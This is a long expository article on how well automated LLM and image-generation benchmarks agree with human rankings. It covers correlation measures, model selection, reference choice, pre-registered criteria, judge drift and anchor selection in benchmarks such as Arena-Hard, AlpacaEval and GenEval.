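Some metrics give scores with many decimal places, so two scores almost never tie. To treat these metrics fairly, Deutsch and colleagues use tie calibration, which counts two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. They choose the threshold that gives the metric its highest accuracy. The best threshold for one year's data did not always suit the next year's. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, cite later research that found the approach unreliable, so they use pairwise accuracy only on whole translation systems.

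### Closely matched models

Near-ties between models are a bigger problem for benchmarks than exact ties. A typical validation set includes some very strong and some very weak models, and almost any sensible test will rank the strong ones above the weak ones. But developers often need to compare two versions of the same model, which can be nearly tied.

Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated Kendall's τ_b using only pairs of models whose Arena scores differed by no more than a chosen number of points. They left out pairs with overlapping Arena confidence intervals, because the votes had not established which of those models was better. As they lowered the limit, agreement fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and prompts. With GPT-4o as judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, τ_b dropped by 25 points when the models were about 40 Arena points apart. Ties aside, this equals a 12.5-point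 drop in pairwise accuracy.

In Arena's main ranking of November 22, 2026, fewer than 40 points separated first place from 15th. A high correlation over a wide range of models is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can rank the leading models correctly.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ordinary pairwise accuracy gives full credit for a correct order and none for a wrong one, however uncertain either ranking may be. When two models are about equally good, the order in each ranking is close to a coin flip, so the rankings agree on that pair about half the time by luck. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 45 model pairs are this close. If the flips were independent, luck alone would typically move pairwise accuracy up or down by about 3.5 points and the Kendall correlation by 0.07. A benchmark maker who tries several judges and reports the best result will therefore tend to report one that benefited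 from luck.

Soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson and colleagues proposed, gives partial credit instead:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of 1 − |p_h − p_m|

For each pair of systems, p_h is a p-value from the human ratings and p_m is one from the metric. Each is calculated by randomly reassigning the two systems' scores on each item between them, then recalculating the difference in average score, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's average minus the second's is at least as high as in the real data. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means the data don't show which is better.

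| p from people | p from the metric | Ordinary credit | Soft credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |

The metric's evidence is almost the same in the second and third rows, but the slight difference reverses the order, so ordinary credit drops from 1 to 0 while soft credit changes by only 0.10. In the fourth row, the metric ranks with high confidence a pair that people could not separate. Its order happens to match their slight lean, and it gets about half credit.

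On WMT data from 2022 and 2023, Thompson and colleagues found that the soft version of pairwise accuracy changed less when they removed systems or translations, and distinguished better between metrics. In one language pair, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct pairwise accuracies between them, but each had its own soft score. Across the data, the soft version found 31% more statistically significant differences between metrics. WMT made the soft version its official measure for whole systems in 2024.

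### Arena-Hard-Auto's three measures

Li and colleagues brought uncertainty into the validation of AI benchmarks in the same year, with three measures of their own.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. If two scores are independent and equally uncertain, their intervals separate only when the gap between the scores is about 1.4 times what an ordinary significance test requires. Separability uses no human data, so a benchmark could reach 100% with every pair in the wrong order.

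Confidence agreement also uses the human ranking. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the human ranking both separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either does not separate them. Confidence agreement is the average score over all pairs.

The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. From the bootstrap, Li and colleagues estimate the probability P that the benchmark would place one model below the other. They set O to 1 if the human ranking does so and to 0 if it does not, then calculate

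Brier score = average over all pairs of (P − O)²

Lower scores are better. A correct forecast scores 0.01 if made with 90% confidence and 0.16 if made with 60% confidence. A wrong forecast made with 90% confidence scores 0.81. A benchmark that forecast every pair with 50% confidence would score 0.25.

Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 20 models, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, on three LLM-judged benchmarks with Arena's English-language ranking of April 13, 2024. The second row of figures shows their Kendall results converted into pairs of models, again assuming no ties.

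| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Model pairs in the voters' order | 171 of 190 | 169 of 190 | 156 of 190 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench's Spearman correlation is nearly as high as the others'. Its confidence agreement is far lower because, with only 160 prompts, its intervals were so wide that it separated just 43 pairs, and most of the rest scored 0. It still ordered 82% of pairs the same way the voters did. Its Brier score is better than AlpacaEval's because AlpacaEval was confident in more of its mistakes.

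The confidence agreement figures don't fit the paper's definition. A pair can score 1 only if the benchmark separates it, so an average over all pairs could never exceed separability. Yet agreement is 90.9% where separability is 87.4%, and 26.6% where separability is 22.6%. The likely explanation is that the average includes only pairs that the human ranking separates, as described in Arena's announcement of the benchmark. These figures are therefore not comparable with ones averaged over every pair.

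The choice of measure can also change which judge looks better. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro as Arena-Hard-Auto's judge, Spearman correlation rose from 93.2% to 95.2%, while confidence agreement fell from 90.9% to 84.8%.

### Which human ranking is behind each figure

The headline figures for Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement with people are 89.1%, 90.9% and 98.6%. They come from a mix of measures and reference rankings, and the 98.6% figure has two separate origins.

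| Figure | Measure | Reference ranking | Misordered model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.1% (announcement) | Confidence agreement | Arena, English, April 13, 2024 | Not given |
| 90.9% (paper) | Confidence agreement | Arena, English, April 13, 2024 | 19 of 190 |
| 98.6% (paper's appendix) | Confidence agreement | Arena, English "Hard Prompts" | 12 of 190 |
| 98.6% (paper's main text) | Confidence agreement and Spearman | Arena, English "Hard Prompts", with style control on both sides | 6 of 190 |

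Neither document explains the small difference between 89.1% and 90.9%. The paper's abstract reports a "98.6% correlation with human preference rankings", which matches only the last row, where the Spearman figure is 98.6%. The Spearman figure for the general English ranking is 93.2%.

Li and colleagues chose the benchmark's 500 prompts for their difficulty, so it is reasonable to compare the benchmark with votes on hard prompts. This comparison is a fairer test of whether the judge's choices match people's preferences on such prompts. The 93.2% is the better figure for predicting which model ordinary Arena visitors would prefer, but it describes 20 models from the spring of 2024.

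## How much does the figure depend on which models and which reference are chosen?

Length-controlled AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark of 805 general instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer from the tested model with a baseline model's, and a regression then estimates what the win rate would have been if the two answers had been equally long. In 2024, four teams published a Spearman correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and Arena's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported 0.98. Li and colleagues found 0.92, *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 0.82, and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found 0.30.

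### One benchmark, four figures

| Reported by | Spearman | Models compared | Arena ranking used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 0.98 | 38 | Early 2024 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.92 | The 20 highest on Arena that AlpacaEval also listed | English, April 13, 2024 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.82 | 9 according to the caption, but probably 7 | English, about April 2024 |
| Raju and colleagues | 0.30 | 10 | July 25, 2024 |

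The first three figures can all be correct. Li and colleagues kept only the top 20 models, which removed many of the easy comparisons between strong and weak ones. Zhao and colleagues' figure seems to rest on fewer models than the nine they state. For nine models without ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.8214 would require the squared rank differences to add up to 21.4, but that sum is always a whole number. The figure does fit seven models with a sum of 10, and an appendix caption mentions seven. With so few models, moving one of them two places and swapping two other pairs of neighbours is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.82.

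By the same arithmetic, the MT-Bench figure in that table is consistent with a test of six models, while the figure for Auto-Arena, the paper's own benchmark, is consistent with a test of nine. Zhao and colleagues therefore probably compared benchmarks that they had tested on different sets of models.

The 0.30 is probably a miscalculation. In the same table, Raju and colleagues give Arena-Hard-Auto a Spearman correlation of only 0.187 but a confidence agreement of 75.5%. Ten models make 45 pairs, so 75.5% means that at least 34 pairs were in Arena's order, and with that many correct pairs the Spearman correlation cannot fall below about 0.33. Li and colleagues' published Arena-Hard-Auto scores for the same ten models have a correlation of about 0.92 with the order in which Raju and colleagues list the models, which appears to be Arena's. Raju and colleagues also report the same correlation,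 0.0787, for three different judges on their own benchmark. They attribute this low value to a few misordered models near the top, but errors that small could not lower the correlation so far.

### Wide and narrow ranges of models

The most systematic study of these effects is *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* by Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks (over 50 according to the abstract) and recalculated the agreement between pairs of benchmarks under different choices of models and reference. They also released BenchBench, a package for such comparisons.

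To study how the range of model quality affects agreement, they drew some sets of models at random from all the models and others from neighbouring places in a ranking, such as third to seventh. For sets of the same size, agreement was lower on average among neighbours, and the difference was larger for smaller sets. They add that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

Testing models that vary widely in quality can substantially raise a benchmark's correlation with the true order. Suppose 15 models fall into a strong, a medium and a weak group of five each. A benchmark always tells the groups apart but orders the models within each group at random. Of the 105 pairs of models, it correctly orders all 75 that are between groups and, by luck, about half of the other 30. On average, its Kendall correlation with the true order is 0.71 and its Spearman correlation is 0.89. Among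 the five strong models alone, both correlations average zero.

Despite the 0.89, this benchmark would not help someone choose between leading models. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting agreement at several levels of detail, such as groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

### How many models are enough?

Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of models and found that the Kendall correlation between the same two benchmarks varied with a standard deviation of up to about 0.25. For Arena and MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0.65, which means the benchmarks ranked about 83% of pairs of models in the same order, to 0.99, which means they agreed on nearly all pairs.

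A standard approximation roughly estimates the uncertainty in the three plausible AlpacaEval figures. It treats each set of models as a random sample from a larger population, although none of the sets was chosen at random.

| Models | Spearman | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.15 to 0.97 |

The seven-model result is compatible with almost any positive correlation. The other two intervals barely overlap, so the narrower range of models probably explains part of the drop from 0.98 to 0.92.

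Even 38 models may be too few to compare two good benchmarks. Dubois and colleagues found that correcting for response length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but their bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of how well models converse in European languages, compares its ranking of five models with four other rankings. The Kendall correlation is 0.60 with Arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.20 with HLE (very hard expert questions) and 0.00 with BrowseComp (difficult web searches). If there are no ties, this means that these rankings put 8, 7, 6 and 5 of the ten pairs of models, respectively, in the same order as the study does. A random ranking of five models would reach 0.60 or higher about 12% of the time, so the paper is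 right to call the figures descriptive.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend at least ten models, and preferably more. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares methods of measuring how persuasive models are, follows this advice and uses 15. According to the paper, the standard error of a rank correlation with 15 models is about 0.27 if the true correlation is near zero, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. Finer distinctions need more models. By the approximation used above, an observed correlation of 0.90 from 15 models has an interval from about 0.71 to 0.97.

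Adding models can also raise one benchmark's correlation with Arena while lowering another's. When Zhao and colleagues added six newer models to their comparison, AlpacaEval's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.76, while MT-Bench's rose from 0.83 to 0.89. The correlation for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests with answer keys, rose from −0.15 to 0.33.

They also report that Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but this is hard to believe. Li and colleagues' published scores put all six newer models above the six older models that appear in both papers, as one would expect. A change in the leaderboard data or a calculation error could explain the fall at least as well as a real loss of agreement.

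### The choice of reference

Li and colleagues' results show how changing the reference ranking affects the figure when the models stay the same. They used both Arena's general English ranking and its ranking for hard English prompts, corrected for style. The table again converts Kendall correlations into pairs of models.

| Benchmark | Pairs in the order of the general ranking | Pairs in the order of the corrected hard-prompt ranking |
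|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 171 of 190 | 176 of 190 |
| AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | 169 of 190 | 162 of 190 |
| MT-Bench | 156 of 190 | 169 of 190 |

AlpacaEval beats MT-Bench by 13 pairs on the first reference and loses by 7 on the second, although both references come from Arena voters. The second reference uses harder prompts and also corrects for style, so the table does not show which change caused the reversal. Arena-Hard-Auto's Spearman correlation was 0.932 with the general ranking, 0.967 with the uncorrected hard-prompt ranking and 0.949 with the corrected one, and a benchmark maker could defend any of the three figures.

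References from different sources can disagree much more. Perlitz and colleagues found that an earlier version of AlpacaEval, which had no length control, had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Arena's correlation was 0.87 with MT-Bench and 0.36 with the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each figure came from 20 randomly drawn models.

However, some of the variation that Perlitz and colleagues attribute to the reference is due to the models. If every figure had been based on the same 20 models, AlpacaEval and Arena would have disagreed on the order of 9% of model pairs, and Arena and MT-Bench on 6.5%. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench could then have disagreed on at most 15.5% of pairs, the sum of the two, which means a Kendall correlation of at least 0.69. The reported correlation is 0.57, so, ties aside, the figures must come from different sets of models.

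*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, on the same ten models. Both test whether a model can rate the severity of software vulnerabilities and identify who was behind an attack. The two benchmarks' rankings of the models had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29 for rating severity and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The benchmarks use incompatible rules for extracting answers from the models' text, handling different names for the same attacker, and scoring, which may explain much of the disagreement. A third benchmark on the same topic could look good or bad depending on which of these two its makers chose as the reference.

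The same problem arises when researchers validate LLM judges. *Reliability without Validity* ranked 21 judges on several sets of answer pairs. The judges' kappas spanned 13.5 points on MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, and 60.4 points on JudgeBench, where the standard is objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 19th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 16th to 5th. The MT-Bench scores were so close that tiny differences could move a judge several places, so these shifts exaggerate how much the two standards conflict. The paper recommends validating a judge on at least two references, covering both preference and correctness.

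### Pearson, Kendall and fixed thresholds

Many researchers call agreement "high" if the correlation exceeds a fixed threshold, often 0.7 or 0.8. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson correlations tend to be about 0.2 higher than Kendall correlations for the same data, so a threshold of 0.8 is much easier to pass with Pearson. One of the studies they reviewed used 0.8 for both.

The gap seems to be smaller for benchmarks that agree well. The line that Perlitz and colleagues fitted to their data is

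Pearson = 0.86 × Kendall + 0.21

The line gives a Pearson correlation of 0.47 at a Kendall correlation of 0.3, a gap of 0.17, and a Pearson correlation of 0.90 at a Kendall correlation of 0.8, a gap of 0.10. Subtracting 0.2 from a high Pearson correlation would therefore underestimate the Kendall correlation.

### BenchBench's remedies

Perlitz and colleagues tested three remedies. The first is to average several suitable benchmarks into one reference, using each model's average win rate against the other models. The second is to choose the correlation measure and its threshold systematically. The third is to use at least ten models drawn at random from the whole field. The table shows how much the measured agreement varied between comparisons.

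| Method | Standard deviation of the results |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary choices | 0.31 |
| Combined reference | 0.23 |
| Systematic choice of measure | 0.23 |
| More models, drawn at random | 0.20 |
| All three remedies | 0.10 |

Together, the remedies reduce the spread by 67%, so two teams that follow them should get much more similar answers about the same benchmark. But a standard deviation of 0.10 is still large. If one benchmark has a correlation of 0.85 and another 0.80, the difference could easily come from the remaining choices.

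A smaller spread also doesn't show that the figure is correct or that it measures the right thing. Drawing models from the whole field gives stable results, but it also includes the easy pairs that raised the correlation in the 15-model example, so the separate figures for neighbouring models matter.

A combined reference is hard to build for human preference. Arena is by far the best-known source of votes, and if its ranking were mixed with tests of knowledge or reasoning, the result would no longer measure only what people like. Perlitz and colleagues advise combining only benchmarks that suit the purpose of the comparison. A benchmark maker who wants to predict votes may do better to use several Arena rankings, such as those with and without style control, and report each result separately.

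### A pass mark set by other benchmarks

BenchBench has no fixed threshold for good agreement. It first calculates how well many other benchmarks agree with the same reference, then expresses the new benchmark's result as a z-score:

z = (new benchmark's correlation − average correlation of the others) / standard deviation of the others

The new benchmark passes if z is above −1, so it can be somewhat worse than average and still pass.

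A benchmark can pass this test just because the other benchmarks are also weak. Suppose the others have an average correlation of 0.30 with the reference and a standard deviation of 0.10. A new benchmark with a correlation of 0.22 would pass because it is less than one standard deviation below the average, although it is a poor guide to the reference ranking. If the average were 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.02, a benchmark with a correlation of 0.87 would fail. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks pass, however good or bad the group is overall.

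Perlitz and colleagues have good reason to use a relative rule, because what counts as a high correlation depends on the set of models. A correlation of 0.5 might be excellent among five closely matched models but would be poor among 30 very different ones. Fixed thresholds ignore this. For instance, *Benchmark^2* (2026) averages a benchmark's Kendall correlations with others in its field and counts anything above 0.7 as high. The invented benchmark averaged 0.71, above that threshold, even though it could not rank models within its three groups.

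The z-score helps identify a benchmark that is unusually different from its peers. It can't show that a benchmark is good enough to replace the reference, because that depends on how many wrong decisions a user can accept. To judge that, readers need the correlation itself and the number of misordered pairs, preferably next to the result of a trivial method, such as ranking models by price.

### A test against real outcomes

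*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) compares two rankings of the same 12 AI models. In the benchmark, the models act as managers of simulated bank call centres and forecast the effects of changes such as moving staff to the evening or introducing an AI voice agent. The first ranking is based on the quality of these forecasts. The second, used as the reference, is based on how well the models forecast the results of 33 changes that real organisations had made, working from disguised descriptions. Because the reference ranking comes from real outcomes, a high correlation between the two rankings is not evidence that people would prefer the answers of the top-ranked models.

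The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.92. Siddiqui and Perera calculated the interval by resampling the 33 changes 2,000 times while keeping the 12 models and their benchmark scores fixed. The observed value is at the top of the interval because a correlation so close to 1 can fall much further than it can rise under resampling.

This interval therefore covers only the uncertainty about which real changes happened to be in the test. The small number of models adds further uncertainty. For a correlation of 0.92 from 12 models, the approximation used for AlpacaEval gives an interval of about 0.72 to 0.98. An interval that covered both sources would be wider than either of these, so the result is good evidence of some agreement but weak evidence that the agreement is as high as 0.9.

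The simulated call centres put 89% of the 66 model pairs in the same order as the real changes did. Ranking the models by price matched that order for 67% of the pairs. Arena's text ranking, which listed only 11 of the models, matched it for 60% of 55 pairs. Arena would have been the wrong reference for someone who needs good forecasts of organisational changes, and a benchmark that agreed closely with it would probably have been less useful to them.

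### Criteria fixed in advance

A benchmark maker can choose among several sets of models, reference rankings and correlation measures, and most combinations are easy to justify afterwards. Suppose five reasonable analyses give results that scatter independently around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the spread that remained after applying all of BenchBench's remedies. On average, the highest of the five would be about 0.87. Real analyses share much of their data, so picking the best one would usually raise the figure by less. But a reader who sees only one figure cannot tell how many others the maker calculated.

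Siddiqui and Perera limited this freedom by writing down five criteria on October 29, 2026, the day before they began running the benchmark. They added a sixth later.

| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of at least 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Lower end of the interval above 0 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of at least 0.4 after leaving out any one source of real changes | 0.73 or higher |
| Correlation of at least 0.4 after leaving out any one model | 0.90 or higher |
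| Evidence that the models differ on the real changes (p below 0.2) | p = 0.07 |
| Correlation of at least 0.4 without changes that models recognised (added later) | 0.83 |

Some of these criteria are lenient. A correlation of 0.4 is modest, and a p-value threshold of 0.2 is far looser than the usual 0.05. But Siddiqui and Perera fixed the first five beforehand, so they could not loosen them after seeing the results. Their plan also allowed a comparison with Arena only if Arena listed every model. One model was missing, so they label the 60% figure as an analysis added afterwards.

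They settled the final list of 33 changes on November 2, after they had the benchmark results. They had initially kept only 10 of 38 candidates, rejecting those that models might recognise, but they readmitted 23 after disguising them more heavily. Leaving out just two of the 33 changes, both at one US bank, lowers the correlation from 0.92 to 0.73.

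## Does agreement found once hold for later models?

Benchmark makers can only compare their ranking with human votes on models that already exist, but people use the benchmark to judge newer models, sometimes for years. The published agreement figure may not apply to those models, even if the items and scoring method stay the same.

### Why an agreement figure can expire

As models improve and the weakest ones drop out of use, a benchmark loses the easy comparisons that raised its original correlation. Items that every model now gets right also no longer distinguish between models. Agreement can therefore fall even if the judge is as accurate as before.

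Developers also use benchmark scores while building models. If they release the highest-scoring of many versions, its score is probably partly due to luck. Models released before the benchmark existed did not have this advantage. Running the benchmark again on the released version would remove the advantage, but would not remove one gained by training the model to write answers that the judge scores highly.

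People's standards may change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes comparing pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when people cast most of these votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat (95% interval for the change over seven months: −1.9 to 1.9 points).

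This suggests that a benchmark that picks the better of two answers will stay valid longer than one that grades each answer as acceptable or not. Chen and colleagues caution that their pooled figure could hide opposite changes in different pairs, and their data end in August 2024.

### Judges that fall behind

A judge can stay the same while the answers it grades change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and then tested them on answers from stronger ones. Each test pair held one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. On competition mathematics, every judge did worse on the stronger models' answers.

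Those answers may be harder to judge, but outdated training explains part of the drop. When Singh and colleagues retrained the judges on answers from stronger models, every judge improved on the same test, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The retrained judges also did about as well as the old ones on the weaker models' answers, so updating a judge is fairly safe. These results concern specially trained judges and the correctness of answers, so they don't show how quickly a general-purpose judge's agreement with human voters declines.

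### GenEval, a documented case of drift

GenEval, a benchmark for image generators, has 553 simple prompts, such as "a dining table". Software, including an object detector, checks whether each image matches its prompt. At its release in 2023, GenEval matched human judgment on 83% of images. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human judgments on images from eight models to see whether this still held. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people each accepted. In the last two columns, the image models worked from more detailed versions of the prompts, as many newer systems do.

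| Image model | GenEval | People | GenEval, expanded prompts | People, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
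| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Because the errors differ between models, they can change the ranking. With the original prompts, GenEval still put 25 of the 28 model pairs in the human order, although it ranked Gemini third and people ranked it first. With the expanded prompts, it matched the human order for only 8 of 15 pairs, about what would be expected by chance.

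That last result is partly due to how close the models had become. People accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of images from the top four, and with 553 images per model, differences that small could be due to chance. The rest comes from the ageing software. The object detector was trained on COCO, an older photo collection in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. In one example, it misidentified the dining table in Bagel's image as a bench and failed the image.

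A general vision-language model that replaces the detector can also become outdated as a judge. Kamath and colleagues tested three such judges, released between August 2024 and September 2025, by asking each a single question about the whole prompt. Each agreed well with people on image models older than itself and less well on newer ones. Agreement fell less when the judge answered a separate question about each object, attribute and relation in the prompt.

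*EPIC* (2026), which presents an image-generation method, adds weaker evidence. It reports that GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of the method's images that GenEval had failed and accepted 190 of them. But GPT-5.5 is not a human judge, and the audit skipped the images that GenEval had passed, so it could not find any that should have failed. Both papers also tested whether images match their prompts, which is narrower than whether people like them.

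### The anchor in Arena-Hard v2.0

Many text benchmarks compare every model with a single fixed one, called the anchor, which can also go out of date. With 22 models, including the anchor, and 750 prompts, a judge gives 15,750 verdicts instead of the 173,250 needed to compare every pair. Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval both use this shortcut.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of anchor matters. The researchers used Arena-Hard v2.0, a later version of the benchmark with 500 difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. Five LLM judges compared every pair of 22 models, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The researchers also ranked the models with each of the 22 as the anchor, then compared the results with Arena's text ranking of September 11, 2025. The table gives the Kendall correlations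 with that human ranking.

| Judge | All pairs compared | Average over anchors | Worst anchor (o3) | Best anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.324 | 0.581 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.514 | 0.510 | 0.305 | 0.590 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.419 | 0.413 | 0.200 | 0.495 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 0.505 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.419 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, changing only the anchor moved the correlation with the human ranking between 0.32 and 0.58. The paper's text gives this gap as 0.19, but its full results give 0.26. These correlations fit a comparison of 21 models, so one of the 22 was probably left out. If so, the benchmark agreed with voters on the order of 139 of the 210 model pairs with the worst anchor and 166 with the best, compared with an average of 105 for random guessing.

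A better anchor would not fix most of the disagreement. When DeepSeek-V3 compared all pairs without an anchor, it still got only about 157 of the 210 right. The remaining errors must come from other sources, such as the judge's preferences, the choice of prompts or near-ties between models.

### Why extreme anchors waste comparisons

The worst anchor for all five judges was o3, which DeepSeek-V3 ranked first. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, DeepSeek-V3 preferred o3's answer to every other model's. If models X and Y both lose to o3 on a prompt, the result gives little evidence about which of them is better. A very weak anchor also makes it hard to distinguish between models, because almost every model beats it.

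Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. A narrow loss and a clear loss count as different, so some prompts are informative even though o3 beat both models. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any anchor.

These shares determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose X does better than Y on 55% of the informative prompts and worse on 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative prompts required is

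n = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 617

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts in total. Even with o3 Mini as the anchor, it would need 1,012. It has 750, so with o3 as the anchor, the same test could reliably detect only splits of about 57 to 43 or wider.

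A test that also uses the size of each verdict needs fewer prompts. For an anchor with an average share of informative prompts, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that this test needs 930 prompts instead of 1,143, but the benchmark has fewer than 930.

Anchors of middling strength generally came closest to the judge's ranking from all pairs. The pattern is less consistent for human preference. Among DeepSeek-V3's 22 anchors, Qwen3 235B was the third worst at reproducing the judge's own ranking but the second best at matching the voters. Choosing a middling anchor therefore reduces waste, but it can't correct a judge whose preferences differ from people's.

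An anchor that sits in the middle of the field when the benchmark comes out will eventually be weaker than almost every model tested. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the anchor again as the field improves, and found that a trial with 10 prompts was enough to identify the least informative candidates. But win rates against a new anchor are not comparable with those against the old one, so the benchmark's makers would have to test earlier models again.

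The average of 0.48 does not show that Arena-Hard's agreement with people has fallen sharply since 2024. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because the 93.2% that Li and colleagues reported then is a Spearman correlation, and the matching Kendall figure is about 0.80. The rest could come from the new prompts, the different judges or the models, which were probably closer in strength than the 2024 group. To show a decline, researchers would have to keep the prompts, judge and measure the same and change only the models.

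### AutoEval and models released after training

Arena has directly tested an automated ranking on later models. Its AutoEval system gives a new model a provisional score in under an hour, before enough people have voted on it. AutoEval takes real prompts and answers from recent battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. A reward model trained on millions of Arena votes scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's answer. Arena treats these probabilities as artificial votes and combines them with human votes on the other models to calculate the new model's score.

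Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to the models released after that date. The rank correlation between its scores and those from human votes was above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval chose the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. When the gap was within 5 points, the human votes themselves could not establish an order.

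The accuracy figures are more useful than the correlation, which depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. A 10-point lead is slight, so AutoEval can detect small differences. But many leading models are closer than that. In the top ten of Arena's main text ranking on November 22, 2026, only 16 of the 45 pairs were more than 10 points apart, and 17 were within 5 points of each other.

AutoEval also had an easier task than an independent benchmark. Human votes still set the scores of the other models, so AutoEval only had to place each new model on an existing scale. Its reward model was trained on votes from the same platform and scored answers to the same kinds of prompts. In addition, Arena is reporting on its own product.

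The test covers seven months at most, and Arena says that reward models must keep up with changing preferences and improving models. The result is good evidence that a recently trained reward model can rank the next few months' releases, but it doesn't show how long that reward model would stay accurate without retraining.

### Testing on held-out models

Benchmark makers can look for some of these problems before new models come out. They can design the benchmark using one group of models, then check its ranking of others they set aside. If agreement is much lower for the held-out models, the benchmark probably fits the peculiarities of the first group.

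*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test benchmarks built by AI agents. Each agent had 16 hours to create about 50 tasks and a scoring program that would reproduce the ranking from a much more expensive benchmark. That benchmark was either SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) or Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work). The agents could see the results of seven models while they worked. Three other models stayed hidden until the end, when the researchers collected new answers from all ten.

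Collecting new answers matters even for the seven visible models. An agent running GLM-5.2 reached 75% pairwise accuracy on these models while building its SWE-bench substitute, but the final version of the substitute scored only 55% on their new answers.

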